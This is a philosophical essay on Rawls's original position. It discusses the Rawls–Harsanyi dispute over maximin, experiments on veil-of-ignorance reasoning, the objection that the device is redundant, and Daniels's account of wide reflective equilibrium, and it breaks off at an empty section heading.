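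Rawls does not recommend maximin for ordinary decisions, and he gives a counterexample himself. Suppose one option pays either nothing or *n* dollars, while the other pays either 1/*n* dollars or one dollar. If *n* is a million, following maximin means giving up the chance of a million dollars to guarantee a ten-thousandth of a cent. Harsanyi's example is a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that he can reach only by plane. Since the plane might crash, maximin requires him to stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi grants that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but he thinks it does so only where maximising expected utility would work as well or nearly as well.

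Rawls's defence is that the choice in the original position is exceptional. The parties make it once, cannot renegotiate it, and will find that it affects everything they can later do. Rawls's two principles guarantee them basic liberties and a social minimum, which a principle of utility does not. He does not assume that the parties are timid, because the veil hides their attitudes to risk from them. According to the encyclopedia, even someone who loves gambling has reason to be careful here, since he might be born into a repressive society that never lets him gamble.

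Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose I offer you a choice between $100 if a candidate wins the next election and $100 if he loses. Whichever bet you take, you are acting as if that outcome were at least as likely as the other. By the same reasoning, someone who follows maximin is acting as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly so. In the example of the three schemes, suppose a party wants the highest expected income and thinks she is equally likely to be in either of the two better-off groups. She will choose A only if she puts her chance of being in the worst-off group above about 73 per cent. It is hard to see why she would think this of a group that contains a third of the population.

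But the chooser could use equal odds, maximise expected utility and still reject a risky scheme, if falling below some level of income would be a catastrophe for her and rising above it would bring her almost nothing. Rawls later moved in this direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in *Justice as Fairness* he gave the absence of probabilities only a minor role and relied mainly on the conditions about what the chooser can and cannot accept.

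These conditions support the difference principle less than one might expect. Suppose nobody can live decently on less than 25. Scheme C then has an outcome that the parties could not accept. But they could accept the worst income in B, which is 30, and they may care a good deal about the difference between an average of 45 and one of 60. So Rawls's conditions give them good reason to reject C, but not to prefer A to B. The encyclopedia accordingly presents the maximin argument as one against principles that guarantee no basic liberties, fair opportunities or social minimum, and says that Rawls makes his main argument for the difference principle elsewhere. In his introduction to the paperback edition of *Political Liberalism*, Rawls accepted that a reasonable liberal conception of justice might replace the difference principle with a guaranteed minimum and a general aim of improving well-being.

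Some of Rawls's reasons for caution concern rationality. He thinks that rational belief should not rely on probabilities without evidence, and that prudence requires special care over a permanent choice with very high stakes. Others are moral. He argues that the parties should be able to justify their choice to other people, including descendants who will have to live with it, and he objects to basing principles of justice on people's taste for gambling. Harsanyi thinks the appeal to descendants supports his own side, because any descendant who was not among the worst off could complain that his ancestor had given the worst off undue priority.

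The conditions about acceptable and unacceptable outcomes combine prudence with a moral ideal. If a party has an overriding interest in freedom of conscience, it is prudent for her to protect it. But Rawls gives her that interest because she represents a free and equal person, which is a moral ideal. The missing probabilities are similar. What the parties should do without them is a question about rationality, but Rawls decided that they should lack them. He could have told the parties how large each group was without enabling anyone to favour himself, since they still wouldn't know which group was theirs. So he needs some reason for the thicker veil besides preventing bias.

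### Many models and two moral ideals

In *Rational choice and the original position*, Gaus and Thrasher (2015) defend the idea that rational choice itself justifies principles. According to their Fundamental Derivation Thesis, the justification of a principle J derives from the conclusion that J is the rational choice of some chooser or choosers P under conditions C. They reject the view that the choice is only evidence that J is correct or a way to help us see this. But they don't say that the justification comes *entirely* from the choice, because the conditions C also matter to it.

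Their subtitle refers to the "(many) models of Rawls and Harsanyi", and their formula allows for many. Harsanyi's P is an individual who has an equal chance of being anyone and who maximises expected utility. Rawls's P in 1971 is a group of parties who want primary goods and have no probabilities. In his later writings the parties also want to develop and exercise their moral powers, which gives them a stronger reason to protect their liberties. Each model might produce a sound derivation, but the conclusions would differ. Someone who accepts the thesis therefore still has to argue for one choice of P and C over the others. *Rawls and decision theory* (2010), a blog post, makes the same point about maximin. Since reasonable decision theorists disagree about whether the rule is rational, Rawls needs further reasons for describing the choice as he does.

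Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls–Harsanyi Dispute*, thinks these further reasons are moral. He argues that Rawls and Harsanyi are trying to model different moral ideals and that neither wins. Many commentators instead take the dispute to be about how to apply decision theory to Rawls's original position, and they side with Harsanyi. On Moehler's view, the dispute shows which ideals we would have to assume to justify Rawls's principles or the principle of average utility.

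Harsanyi illustrates the difference with two patients who have pneumonia when there is only enough of an antibiotic to treat one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover completely, while the second has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. Harsanyi thinks the difference principle requires us to treat the second patient because he is worse off, whereas utilitarianism and common sense favor treating the first because the drug would do him much more good. In a 1974 paper, Rawls answered that maximin was never meant for small-scale decisions such as a doctor's. Harsanyi finds this answer feeble because the same question arises when a whole society divides its medical resources among several hundred thousand patients.

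Rawls and Harsanyi also disagree about what respect for the cancer patient involves. According to Harsanyi, Rawls thinks that letting a greater total benefit override the interests of the worse off treats them merely as a means, which Kant forbade. Harsanyi replies that we treat someone as a means when we use his body or abilities without proper concern for him, and that we don't do that when we give a drug he never owned to someone who needs it more. He adds that if giving the drug away did use the cancer patient, giving absolute priority to his smaller benefit would be an even worse way of using the other patient.

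Moehler's diagnosis fits these exchanges better than the one he rejects. If someone proved that rational people always maximise expected utility, Rawls could accept the proof and still describe the parties' interests so that no economic gain could make up for losing a basic liberty. If someone refuted the principle of indifference, Harsanyi could keep his equal odds as a way of giving everyone's interests equal weight. One side may still have the better case, because people can argue about moral ideals too, as Harsanyi does with his example of the two patients.

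### What people chose in a laboratory

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tried to find out what real people would choose. In *Choosing Justice* (1992), they argue that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed partly because each was reasoning alone, and that a single theorist may be unable to predict how people with different values and experiences would reach a consensus.

*Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) reports the early experiments. According to another blog post, *Rawls Part III* (2003), the participants were undergraduates in groups of five. The researchers gave each group a list of principles for distributing income and approximated the conditions of the original position, including a veil of ignorance. They tested two predictions that they drew from Rawls: that each group would agree unanimously on a principle,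 and that it would choose the difference principle.

The groups reached a consensus, but not on the difference principle. They "overwhelmingly" preferred the principle of maximising average income while guaranteeing a minimum. In the example of the three schemes, this principle selects B if the minimum is above 10 and no higher than 30. Researchers in Poland later repeated the initial experiments.

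Rawls could reasonably deny that this refutes him. His claim is about what imaginary parties would rationally choose, and the students did not fit his description of those parties. They knew their own religions, values and attitudes to risk. Nothing they could lose in the laboratory was as important as freedom of conscience or a lifetime's income, so his conditions for using maximin hardly applied. The students may also have thought a guaranteed minimum fair before they arrived. Frohlich and Oppenheimer insist, however, that they were not surveying existing beliefs and that the experimental conditions encouraged impartial reasoning.

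The experiments are better evidence that the choice depends on the set-up. With real people, group discussion and only income at stake, the groups chose a principle that balances several aims without a fixed rule for weighing them, which Rawls calls intuitionistic. They did not maximise the minimum, as Rawls expected, or simply maximise the average. People who adopt such a principle have to decide how high the minimum should be, and they cannot work that out just from not knowing who they are.

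### Judgments about fair choosing and judgments about results

Anyone who uses the original position therefore has to choose between descriptions of it, and can appeal to two sorts of considered judgment in doing so. Judgments about fair choosing concern what people choosing principles may know, whose interests they must consider, and what risks they may take on behalf of others. An example is "Nobody should gamble with the prospects of people who will have to live with the outcome." Judgments about results concern the principles themselves and the societies they would produce, such as "It is unjust for some people to live on 10 while others receive 120."

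Two philosophers could agree that the parties should not use probabilities, but for different reasons. One already believed, before she saw any of the schemes, that it is wrong to gamble with other people's prospects. The other noticed that parties with equal odds might choose scheme C, which he thinks is unjust. If a third person asks why he should reject C, the first philosopher can reply that people choosing fairly would reject it, which is a reason he may not have had before. The second can give the same reply, but he would only be repeating his own opinion of C. Critics who accuse Rawls of rigging the description think he is in the second philosopher's position.

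Rawls's treatment of saving for future generations shows how one problem can lead to either kind of assumption. Harsanyi points out that the difference principle seems to forbid such saving. Technical progress will probably make later generations richer anyway, so saving would transfer resources from the poor to the rich. Rawls originally avoided this result by assuming that the parties, who are otherwise self-interested, care about their descendants. Harsanyi calls the assumption ad hoc, and it does look as if Rawls adopted it to justify saving. In the revised edition of his book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls says that the parties can assume instead that all earlier generations have followed the same principles they are choosing. This assumption also gives them a reason to require saving, but one can defend it without mentioning saving, on the ground that no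 generation should exempt itself from principles it would want others to follow.

Harsanyi also relies on both sorts of judgment. He criticises maximin as a way of choosing by arguing that it would be absurd to refuse the job in Chicago for fear of a plane crash, and its results by arguing that the antibiotic should go to the patient who would recover.

People often hold a condition for both reasons, and they may not know which matters more to them. They can test this by asking whether they would keep the condition if it led to a result they disliked. The first philosopher might discover that a ban on gambling with other people's prospects sometimes requires A, though she had always preferred B. If she still accepts the ban, her belief about how to choose fairly has given her a reason to reconsider B. If she drops it at once, she was probably relying on her judgment about results.

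## If the principles already fit our judgments, is the original position redundant?

Rawls accepts a description of the original position only if the principles that the parties would choose fit our considered judgments. It can therefore look as though the judgments have done all the work before the parties begin to deliberate. The redundancy objection is the charge that the original position adds no justification to principles that already fit. One can set it out like this:

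1. If principles of justice are in reflective equilibrium with a person's considered judgments, she has as much justification for accepting them as anyone can have.
2. She should accept a description of the original position only if the parties would choose principles that are in reflective equilibrium with her considered judgments.
3. So she has to know which principles are in reflective equilibrium with her judgments before she can accept the description.
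4. Once she knows that, she already has the justification mentioned in step 1.
5. So she gains no further justification by learning that the parties would choose the same principles.

The 1987 doctoral dissertation *Contract Theory and Moral Justification* treats Rawls's contract as a convenient way to model our intuitions about which constraints are reasonable. It therefore concludes that reflective equilibrium is the "sole source of justification" for his two principles.

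Two steps of the argument are open to question. Step 3 assumes that she has finished comparing principles with judgments before she uses the original position. Step 1 doesn't specify which considered judgments the principles must fit, and some of hers may be about how people ought to choose principles. Critics have also made the objection in several ways, and a reply that works against one version may fail against another.

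### A harmony already established

Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), reaches the objection by asking what a hypothetical contract could prove. Suppose two people are playing poker and find mid-hand that the deck is one card short. One suggests abandoning the hand, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. She might reply that he would have agreed to abandon it if anyone had raised the possibility before the game, but he isn't bound by an agreement he never made. Her real argument is that abandoning the hand is fair, and the imaginary agreement only draws attention to this.

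If the original position works the same way, the two principles need some other argument, and reflective equilibrium is the obvious candidate. Dworkin grants that the principles may well be in equilibrium with most people's political convictions, or could be after some adjustment. He asks of the original position, "What can the idea contribute to a harmony already established?"

Dworkin considers the answer that we may think a principle is acceptable only if it was a good bet for everyone it governs, given what they knew at some suitable earlier time. The original position would then show that Rawls's principles meet a standard we already hold. Dworkin replies that a good bet at one time may be a poor reason to coerce someone later. A man who bet on an outsider in a horse race might have been wise to sell his ticket before the start for twice what he paid, but it doesn't follow that someone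 may take it from him for that sum when the horse is about to win. People also don't ordinarily believe that principles must be ones they would choose if they had forgotten who they were.

A better answer is that the fit is incomplete. Rawls is confident that slavery and religious persecution are unjust, but he is much less sure how wealth should be distributed and looks to the principles for guidance there. A critic can reply that the original position is still redundant, because we could find the principles that best explain our confident judgments and apply them directly to wealth.

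But our confident judgments may fit more than one set of principles. Two citizens might agree that slavery, persecution and racial discrimination are unjust, and that basic liberties come before economic gains. One of them also accepts the difference principle, while the other wants the highest average income compatible with a guaranteed minimum. Both theories fit every conviction the citizens share, yet they can lead to different choices of economy, as in the example of the three income schemes. Lyons (1974) argues more generally in *The Nature of the Contract Argument* that our considered judgments cover a limited range of cases, so several sets of principles could express them, and that we have no clear rules for deciding which does it best.

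Suppose the citizens also agree about what would make a choice of principles fair. They can check a description of the original position against their judgments about slavery and persecution, and then use it to compare their two proposals about wealth. They do not need to know beforehand which complete set of principles is in equilibrium with their judgments, so step 3 of the objection is false in their case. The parties' choice may give one of the citizens a reason to change his mind.

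This reply works only if the citizens can agree on enough of the description of the original position, including how much risk the parties may take, without relying on their opinions about wealth. A citizen who insists on maximin because he already favours the difference principle has only restated his opinion.

### The desired solution

In *Rawls' Theory of Justice—I* (1973), R. M. Hare accused Rawls of rigging the original position to produce the principles he already wanted. Kuklick, in *A Study of Canonization*, calls the review "impassioned and irate" and describes Hare as arguably the most influential moral philosopher in the Western world at the time. Hare's charge goes further than Dworkin's question. If he is right, the original position adds nothing and can mislead people into thinking they have found independent support for principles that Rawls built into the premises.

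In section 24 of *A Theory of Justice*, while explaining why the parties must not know particular facts about themselves, Rawls writes of defining the original position "so that we get the desired solution". He may seem to be admitting that he designed it to yield his own principles. But if the result he wants is only a choice free from bias, a utilitarian can want it just as much.

A procedure can be designed with some results in view without being rigged. Someone who makes a thermometer can mark its scale using melting ice and boiling water, whose temperatures he knows, and then measure a bath whose temperature he doesn't know. He would be rigging the thermometer if he adjusted the scale until the bath came out at the temperature he had announced. Similarly, Rawls can use our judgments about slavery and persecution to test the original position before he applies it to wealth. Hare's charge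 of rigging is weak against the parties' ignorance of their class and religion, which Rawls can defend without assuming anything about the difference principle. It is much stronger against denying the parties knowledge of probabilities and having them use maximin, because these features favour the difference principle over its rivals.

People who doubt Rawls's conclusions can still use the veil to find arguments that depend on knowing one's own position. Suppose a town is deciding whether to limit rents. A landlord says that limits are unjust because owners are entitled to whatever tenants will pay. A tenant asks whether he would defend that rule if he didn't know whether he owned a house or rented one. He might answer that limits discourage building and so make tenants worse off in the end, an argument he could make from either position. If he can't think of an answer, he was probably relying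 on being a landlord. The tenant must answer the same question about her own proposal. Neither has to assume the right answer about rents to use the test.

The imaginary agreement in the poker game has the same use. Dworkin says it makes the point that the solution is so sensible that "only someone with an immediate contrary interest could disagree". He adds, correctly, that one could make the point without it. But people are often bad at noticing how their own interests affect their judgments, and asking them to argue without the relevant knowledge is a practical way to find out.

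The test is only as good as our view of which facts a person should ignore. In *Interpreting the Initial Situation*, Griffin observes that we need an account of what information is morally irrelevant before we can exclude it from the choice. The landlord may have built his house with his own savings, and he may think this supports his entitlement rather than biasing him. The veil hides the fact from him, but it can't show that he is wrong to care about it.

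Dworkin turns this difficulty into a dilemma. Talented people who know their talents may prefer principles that do less for the worst off. If those principles are obviously unfair, we can reject them without the parties. If they are not, we can't justify the parties' ignorance merely as a way of ruling out unfair proposals, because ignorance also changes what it is in their interest to choose.

The dilemma leaves out principles that are unfair but not obviously so. A rule may look fair to everyone who gains from it until they try to defend it without knowing that they gain. Still, Dworkin is right that the veil makes the parties cautious as well as removing biased proposals. A person who already knows his talents needs some further reason to be guided by their caution.

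### A contract with nobody to bargain with

The objection can also target just one part of the original position, the agreement. In *Contracts and Choices*, Hampton (1980) notes that most of Rawls's critics have accepted his claim to be presenting a social contract theory. She argues that no contractual agreement on the two principles occurs in the original position, and that none should. In her view, Part One of *A Theory of Justice* contains a different procedure for selecting the principles, despite Rawls's use of contract language.

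One might doubt that the parties make a contract, because people who make contracts usually want different things and bargain over them, whereas whatever convinces one of Rawls's parties convinces them all. Lyons calls this a contract argument only "in the most attenuated sense". The parties' unanimity also adds no evidence. If a hundred identical calculators give the same answer to a sum, we have no more reason to trust it than if we had used one.

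Rawls could therefore give up the agreement and keep the veil. Harsanyi had already used a single chooser who doesn't know his place in society. If Hampton is right, Rawls misdescribed his procedure, but a choice made behind the veil may still support the principles.

Dworkin admits that nothing in the original position turns on there being more than one party. But he thinks we can learn something from Rawls's decision to begin with a contract. In a contract, each person has a veto, since no agreement exists unless he accepts it. He asks what sort of moral theory would give people this power, and distinguishes three:

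- A goal-based theory starts from some state of affairs that is worth promoting, such as high average welfare. Anyone who accepts it should choose whichever principles best promote the goal. Individual vetoes might prevent this, and if they led to the same principles they would be superfluous.
- A duty-based theory starts from duties, such as a duty to obey God's commandments. It gives us no reason to think that just institutions are the ones that serve each person's interests.
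- A right-based theory starts from the idea that individuals have interests they are entitled to protect. It makes sense to ask which institutions they would veto in exercising their rights.

Dworkin concludes that a deeper, right-based theory must lie behind Rawls's contract. The original position is then a "halfway point" in an argument from some basic right to the two principles.

Dworkin identifies the basic right as a right to equal concern and respect in the design and administration of political institutions. It cannot be a right to a particular liberty, because the parties choose the basic liberties rather than starting with them. Powerful people often have more concern for members of their own class, or more respect for those who share their ideals, and they may not realise it. On this reading, the veil is a way of enforcing the right, because people who don't know their class or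 ideals cannot favour those who share them.

Dworkin asks what the original position adds if the principles already fit our judgments. He answers that it can show what our convictions and Rawls's principles have in common, and that we can use it to work out what equal concern and respect requires. Without it, someone might know that the principles forbid slavery, protect worship and favour the least advantaged, but not see why these requirements belong in one theory.

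Dworkin recognises that people can appeal to equal concern and respect to support equal opportunity, complete equality of income, the greatest average welfare or Rawls's two principles. He regards the original position as a way of testing such arguments. But Harsanyi's chooser, who has an equal chance of being anyone, also gives equal weight to every person's interests. The right to equal concern and respect may therefore explain why the parties don't know their places without explaining why they should refuse to use probabilities.

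The parties' choice supports neither the ideal of free and equal persons nor the right to equal concern and respect. Dworkin calls this right a condition of admission to the original position, so Rawls needs a separate argument against anyone who rejects it.

### One argument or two?

Lyons finds two arguments in *A Theory of Justice*. The coherence argument is that Rawls's principles fit our considered judgments better than rivals such as utilitarianism do. The contract argument is that free and rational people would choose his principles in an initial position of equality. The people in that position never appeal to considered judgments about justice, so the contract argument seems to provide a different kind of support.

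Lyons wants the original position to add to the justification of the principles because he thinks the coherence argument is weak. That argument appears to move in a circle between our present attitudes and the principles that express them. A sceptic might think that "slavery is unjust" merely expresses a sentiment. If we show him a principle that organises this sentiment and many others like it, he may admire the organisation but still ask why the sentiments are correct. An argument from rational choice and general facts about human life would be more impressive.

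But the contract argument also relies on fairness and impartiality, moral values that the sceptic can question. In a footnote, Lyons concedes that the whole argument could be seen as "a special branch of the coherence argument", a way of working out what follows from values we happen to share. He doesn't read it this way because he thinks it would then lose whatever independent force it has, though he isn't sure Rawls would agree. He returned to the comparison in a 1975 chapter, *The Nature and Soundness of the Contract and Coherence Arguments*.

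In the earlier article, he looks for that force in pure procedural justice. If no standard of just distribution exists before people choose one, then a fair procedure for choosing is the best they can do. But Lyons points out that Rawls must then reject every other kind of argument for principles of justice, since each would supply an independent standard. This seems to rule out the coherence argument. Seleme, replying to Lyons and Brian Barry, maintains that the original position can be both a case of pure procedural justice and compatible with coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. This is possible if, as Rawls later held, the procedure is final for the parties but not for us.

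Lyons also gives an example that is a problem for the redundancy objection, although he uses it against Rawls. The members of a society freely and unanimously adopt complete economic equality, then unanimously refuse inequalities that they discover would make everyone richer. They may be irrational if they care only about their own interests, but few people would call their society unjust. Yet Rawls's principles require the inequalities. Rawls softens the conflict by calling such a society "just throughout, but not the best just arrangement". Lyons suspects that self-interested choice has produced something other than a principle of justice. If so, the parties' choice in the original position is not redundant, because it has led to a requirement that our judgments about this society did not already contain, though this does not show that we should accept the requirement.

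Other philosophers accept the reading that Lyons resists. In *Rawls on Justification* (2002), Scanlon distinguishes three ideas of justification in Rawls: reflective equilibrium, derivation from the original position, and public reason, which requires citizens to settle basic political questions by appealing to values everyone has reason to care about. Reflective equilibrium looks inductive because it starts from confident judgments and seeks principles that explain them, while the original position looks deductive because it derives principles from conditions of choice. Scanlon regards reflective equilibrium as the only defensible method and thinks that apparent alternatives are illusory. If he is right, the derivation cannot compete with reflective equilibrium, because we need reflective equilibrium to decide whether to accept the conditions from which the derivation starts.

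Floyd (2015), in *Rawls' Methodological Blueprint*, makes a similar claim about Rawls's whole career. On his account, each person first seeks wide reflective equilibrium. If everyone in a society reaches it on the same principles, the society has reached what Rawls calls full reflective equilibrium. One can describe both steps without mentioning the parties in the original position.

Floyd treats the original position as part of the method of reflective equilibrium. In his account, it represents some of the judgments we start with, such as that wealth and power should not affect a choice of principles. Its value depends at first on how accurately it represents these judgments, and ultimately also on what we think of the principles that result. He quotes Samuel Freeman, another interpreter of Rawls, who calls reflective equilibrium "the framework for understanding those other ideas".

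On this reading, "considered judgments" is ambiguous in step 1 of the redundancy objection. If it means only judgments about results, such as the injustice of slavery, principles could fit all of them and still conflict with what a person believes about fair choosing. It isn't obvious that she would then have all the justification anyone can have. If it also includes her judgments about fair choosing, she has to find out whether the principles fit those too, and Rawls proposes the original position as the way to find out. Using it is part of checking the fit, so she can't establish the fit first and then ask what the original position adds.

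Several commentators read Rawls this way. Brink, in *Rawlsian Constructivism in Moral Theory*, describes the hypothetical contract as Rawls's defence of the claim that his principles are in reflective equilibrium. Silveira, in *Posição original e equilíbrio reflexivo em John Rawls*, argues that considered judgments are used twice, as assumptions behind the choice and as a check on its results, and that the original position and reflective equilibrium form a single coherentist justification. He cites the passage in section 4 where Rawls says that a conception of justice cannot be deduced from self-evident premises and that its justification depends on "the mutual support of many considerations".

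None of this will satisfy a sceptic who doubts every considered judgment, because he will also doubt the ones about how to choose fairly. But he would reject a separate contract argument for the same reason, so Rawls loses little by treating the contract as part of the search for coherence.

### Four senses of "redundant"

People who disagree about whether the original position is redundant may not mean the same thing by the word. It could be redundant in at least four senses:

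- **Logical:** one can state the argument for the principles without mentioning the parties or their choice.
- **Evidential:** the parties' choice gives us no reason to accept the principles beyond the reasons we already had.
- **Explanatory:** the device does not help us understand why these principles are just, or what our judgments about justice have in common.
- **Practical:** people who use the device reach the same judgments as they would have reached without it.

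The objection shows that the original position is logically redundant. The parties are imaginary, and they only draw conclusions from a description we wrote. We could replace them with conditions on our own reasoning, such as not using knowledge of our class or religion and not gambling with other people's basic liberties.

Even if the principles already fit our judgments, the original position can give us further reason to accept them. Suppose two witnesses to a robbery report the same number plate. The police could trace the car from either report, but having both gives them less reason to fear a mistake, provided that neither witness copied the other. Similarly, suppose someone believes that conditions of fair choice are reasonable whatever principles they lead to. If they lead to principles that also fit her judgments about slavery and persecution, each set of judgments adds to her confidence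 in the principles. If she adopted the conditions only because they lead to those principles, they add no further support, just as a copied report would add none. Step 5 of the objection is then true of her, but the objection doesn't show that it is true of everyone who uses the original position. With his independence constraint, Norman Daniels tries to specify when the support is genuine.

Whether the original position is redundant as an explanation depends on Dworkin's reading, which says that a commitment to equal concern and respect connects Rawls's principles with our convictions. If that is right, someone can discover the connection by asking why the parties are denied certain knowledge. She can then state it without mentioning the parties, though the original position would still have helped her understand the principles.

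### What people decide after reasoning behind the veil

Whether the original position is redundant in practice is partly a question for psychologists. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) report seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. They asked some participants to consider a dilemma without knowing which affected person they would be, and then to respond to an ordinary version of the same dilemma. They compared these later responses with those of participants who had not done the exercise.

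One of the dilemmas concerns a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Behind the veil, a participant imagines that she is equally likely to be any of the six. Her chance of surviving is five in six if someone pushes the man and one in six if nobody does. Participants who had first thought about the case this way were more likely to give the utilitarian answer to the ordinary version, in which nobody asked them to imagine being one of the six.

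Huang and colleagues found the same tendency in a medical dilemma, a policy decision about autonomous vehicles, and a real donation to either a more or a less effective charity. They conclude that the effect depends on impartial thinking and cannot be explained by anchoring (letting an earlier answer pull a later one towards it), by reasoning about probabilities, or by taking other people's perspectives in general.

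These results count against practical redundancy, at least for decisions of this sort, but they do not show that the participants' judgments improved. In a 2017 conference abstract, *Veil of Ignorance Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, the same researchers describe the shift as "contrary to the Rawlsian account". In a later essay, *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, they argue that their findings further support consequentialist approaches to ethics, which judge actions by their outcomes.

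That inference is doubtful. In the footbridge case, the experimenters gave participants an equal chance of being each person, as Harsanyi does and Rawls does not. With those odds, and nothing at stake except survival, pushing the man is the best bet. A participant who later approves of pushing him may have overcome an irrational reluctance to use force, or she may have lost sight of something the odds leave out, such as the fact that the man has not agreed to die for the others. Her answer would change in the same way in either case, so to call the change an improvement, we need some reason to think that the equal odds represent everything that matters.

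Research from the COVID-19 pandemic provides better evidence of improvement. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias* (2021), Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked which policy for allocating scarce ventilators people would prefer if they didn't know whether they were younger or older. They ran two preregistered online studies, with 414 and 1,276 participants. Reasoning behind the veil moved preferences towards saving younger patients and reversed older participants' opposition to favouring the young.

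Here we can identify the fault that the exercise corrected, which the researchers reasonably call a self-serving bias. The older participants had a personal stake in the policy, and Rawls would not count a verdict as a considered judgment if the person giving it stood to gain. But it doesn't follow that hospitals should favour the young. A lottery would also avoid favouring anyone because of who they are, and some people support lotteries because they think every patient has an equal claim to treatment. An older woman who completes the exercise and still opposes priority for the young may be thinking of her own chances, or she may have a reason that she would give at any age.

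## Does wide reflective equilibrium give the veil independent support?

The parties' choice gives us a further reason to accept a principle only if we have some reason to accept the description of the original position besides its leading to that principle. The philosopher Norman Daniels argued that Rawls has such reasons and that they come from wide reflective equilibrium, in which a person tests principles against theories about persons and society as well as against her moral judgments.

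### Narrow and wide equilibrium in Rawls

Rawls contrasts the two kinds of equilibrium in section 9 of *A Theory of Justice*. The narrow kind leaves a person with a tidier version of what she already thinks. To reach the wide kind, she considers all the descriptions of her sense of justice that she could plausibly conform her judgments to, together with "all relevant philosophical arguments for them". Her sense of justice may then undergo a "radical shift". Rawls introduced the words "narrow" and "wide" in *The Independence of Moral Theory* (1974–75), and he later regretted leaving them out of *A Theory of Justice*.

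People can reach surprising conclusions even in a narrow equilibrium. Daniels gives an example in an earlier entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Many people begin by thinking that rationing medical care by age is as unacceptable as rationing it by race. On comparing cases, they may notice that everyone ages but people do not change race. If a policy that treats the old and the young differently applies over people's whole lives, it therefore doesn't create inequalities between persons as racial rationing does. Someone who changes her mind for this reason has corrected a judgment, but she has only compared cases with a principle that covers them and hasn't tested the principle against rival moral theories. Other people might reach narrow equilibria that are utilitarian, Kantian or libertarian, and the narrow method gives us no way to choose among them.

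Nobody can consider every rival conception and every argument for it, so Rawls suggests in *The Independence of Moral Theory* that we work out the main conceptions in the philosophical tradition and their most promising refinements.

### Daniels's three sets of beliefs

In a 1979 article Daniels restated wide reflective equilibrium as coherence among three sets of one person's beliefs:

- (a) her considered moral judgments;
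- (b) a set of moral principles;
- (c) the background theories that bear on the choice of principles, such as theories of personal identity or of the role of morality in society.

A narrow equilibrium contains only (a) and (b). In a wide one, the philosophical arguments for and against principles are inferences from the theories in (c), and she may revise a belief in any of the three sets.

This has become the standard account, but it may not be what Rawls meant. Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, points out that Rawls sees the moral theorist as an observer who sets out the structure of people's moral conceptions. For Rawls, anyone seeking either kind of equilibrium is studying "an aspect of human psychology". Daniels keeps the word "wide" but removes the psychology, which Mikhail calls a "terminological sleight of hand". A Harvard course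 handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), adds that Rawls wrote *The Independence of Moral Theory* to show that moral theory is largely independent of theories of knowledge, meaning and personal identity. Daniels includes theories of this kind in (c).

In *On some methods of ethics and linguistics*, Daniels replies to the psychological reading. He argues that finding the principles that characterise someone's moral competence is not the main task of moral philosophy, which also has to choose between competing moral conceptions. If we find that a woman's moral judgments follow utilitarian principles, we can still ask whether she ought to accept those principles, whereas a linguist who has found the rules behind her speech does not ask whether she ought to have that grammar.

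Mikhail has the better case about what Rawls wrote. But Rawls also tells the theorist to keep her role as an observer separate from her role as someone who holds a moral conception. An observer might report that people who had heard all the arguments would accept the two principles. Someone deciding whether to accept them needs to know if the arguments are good, so Daniels's version is more useful to her. The contract still has a purpose on Mikhail's reading. He thinks Rawls uses it to show that the principles are rational, which a description of our sense of justice could not show by itself.

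### Why the veil adds little in a narrow equilibrium

In *Reflective Equilibrium and Archimedean Points*, Daniels (1980) discusses Hare's charge that Rawls rigged the contract and writes, "A rigged contract is redundant."

This objection is strongest when the equilibrium is narrow. Suppose a man's initial judgments about wealth fit the difference principle, but the parties in the original position he describes choose the highest average income instead. Because a narrow equilibrium allows only minor corrections to his initial judgments, he has to change the description until the parties choose something close to the difference principle. He may have had opinions about how to choose fairly, but he has no theory to support them when they conflict with his opinions about wealth, so the parties' choice could not have changed his mind about wealth.

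Daniels agrees that narrow equilibrium is a poor basis for justification, because it puts too little pressure on people to revise judgments that may come from bias, historical accident or ideology. In a wide equilibrium the man could keep his description of the original position and revise his view of wealth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this might be reasonable because people may be more confident of certain conditions on choosing principles than they previously were of any particular principles.

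### The independence constraint

Adding background theories is not enough, because a person may have drawn them from the judgments she wants to support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example.

1. A woman is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and she accepts a principle of justice that says so.
2. She claims further support from two background theories. One is that nobody should be badly off except through their own genuine choices. The other is that nobody is responsible for their choices.
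3. Together the theories imply that nobody should be badly off at all, and so they support her principle.
4. When we ask why she believes that nobody is responsible for their choices, she answers that otherwise some people could justly be very badly off.

Her belief about responsibility depends on the conviction she started with. Without that conviction, the remaining theory would permit people to become very badly off through their own choices. Her three sets of beliefs are consistent, but the principle has no more support than it had at step 1.

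Daniels's independence constraint excludes cases like this. Some considered judgments constrain a person's principles, and some constrain her background theories. The constraint requires that "interesting, nontrivial portions" of these two groups have no members in common. The background theories may still rest on moral judgments, but not wholly on the ones that the principles are meant to fit.

Daniels reads Rawls as arguing from background theories to the contract device, and from the device to the principles. The theory of the person is Rawls's ideal of people as free and equal. The theory of the role of morality is that principles of justice should give citizens a public basis for assessing their institutions. These theories explain why the parties are equals, why a veil hides their social positions and aims, and why they must choose principles that everyone can know and apply. The parties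 then choose the two principles, which we also compare directly with our judgments about slavery, persecution and wealth. Daniels argues that Rawls meets the constraint because the two theories do not merely redescribe the judgments that support the principles.

The requirement that principles be public, for example, can take a strong form that limits how complicated principles can be and how much information people need to apply them. These limits might favour Rawls's principles over some rivals, since a citizen can find out whether she has the vote more easily than she can calculate everyone's utility. But Daniels notes that Rawls does not defend the requirement on this ground.

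Daniels can also explain why Rawls sometimes sounds as if he designed the contract to yield the principles he wanted. Daniels supposes that Rawls started with the principles he preferred and worked backwards to conditions of choice that would yield them. He regards this as a way of finding conditions. We still have to show that they are acceptable, but if we can, it doesn't matter how we found them.

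### A toy calculation

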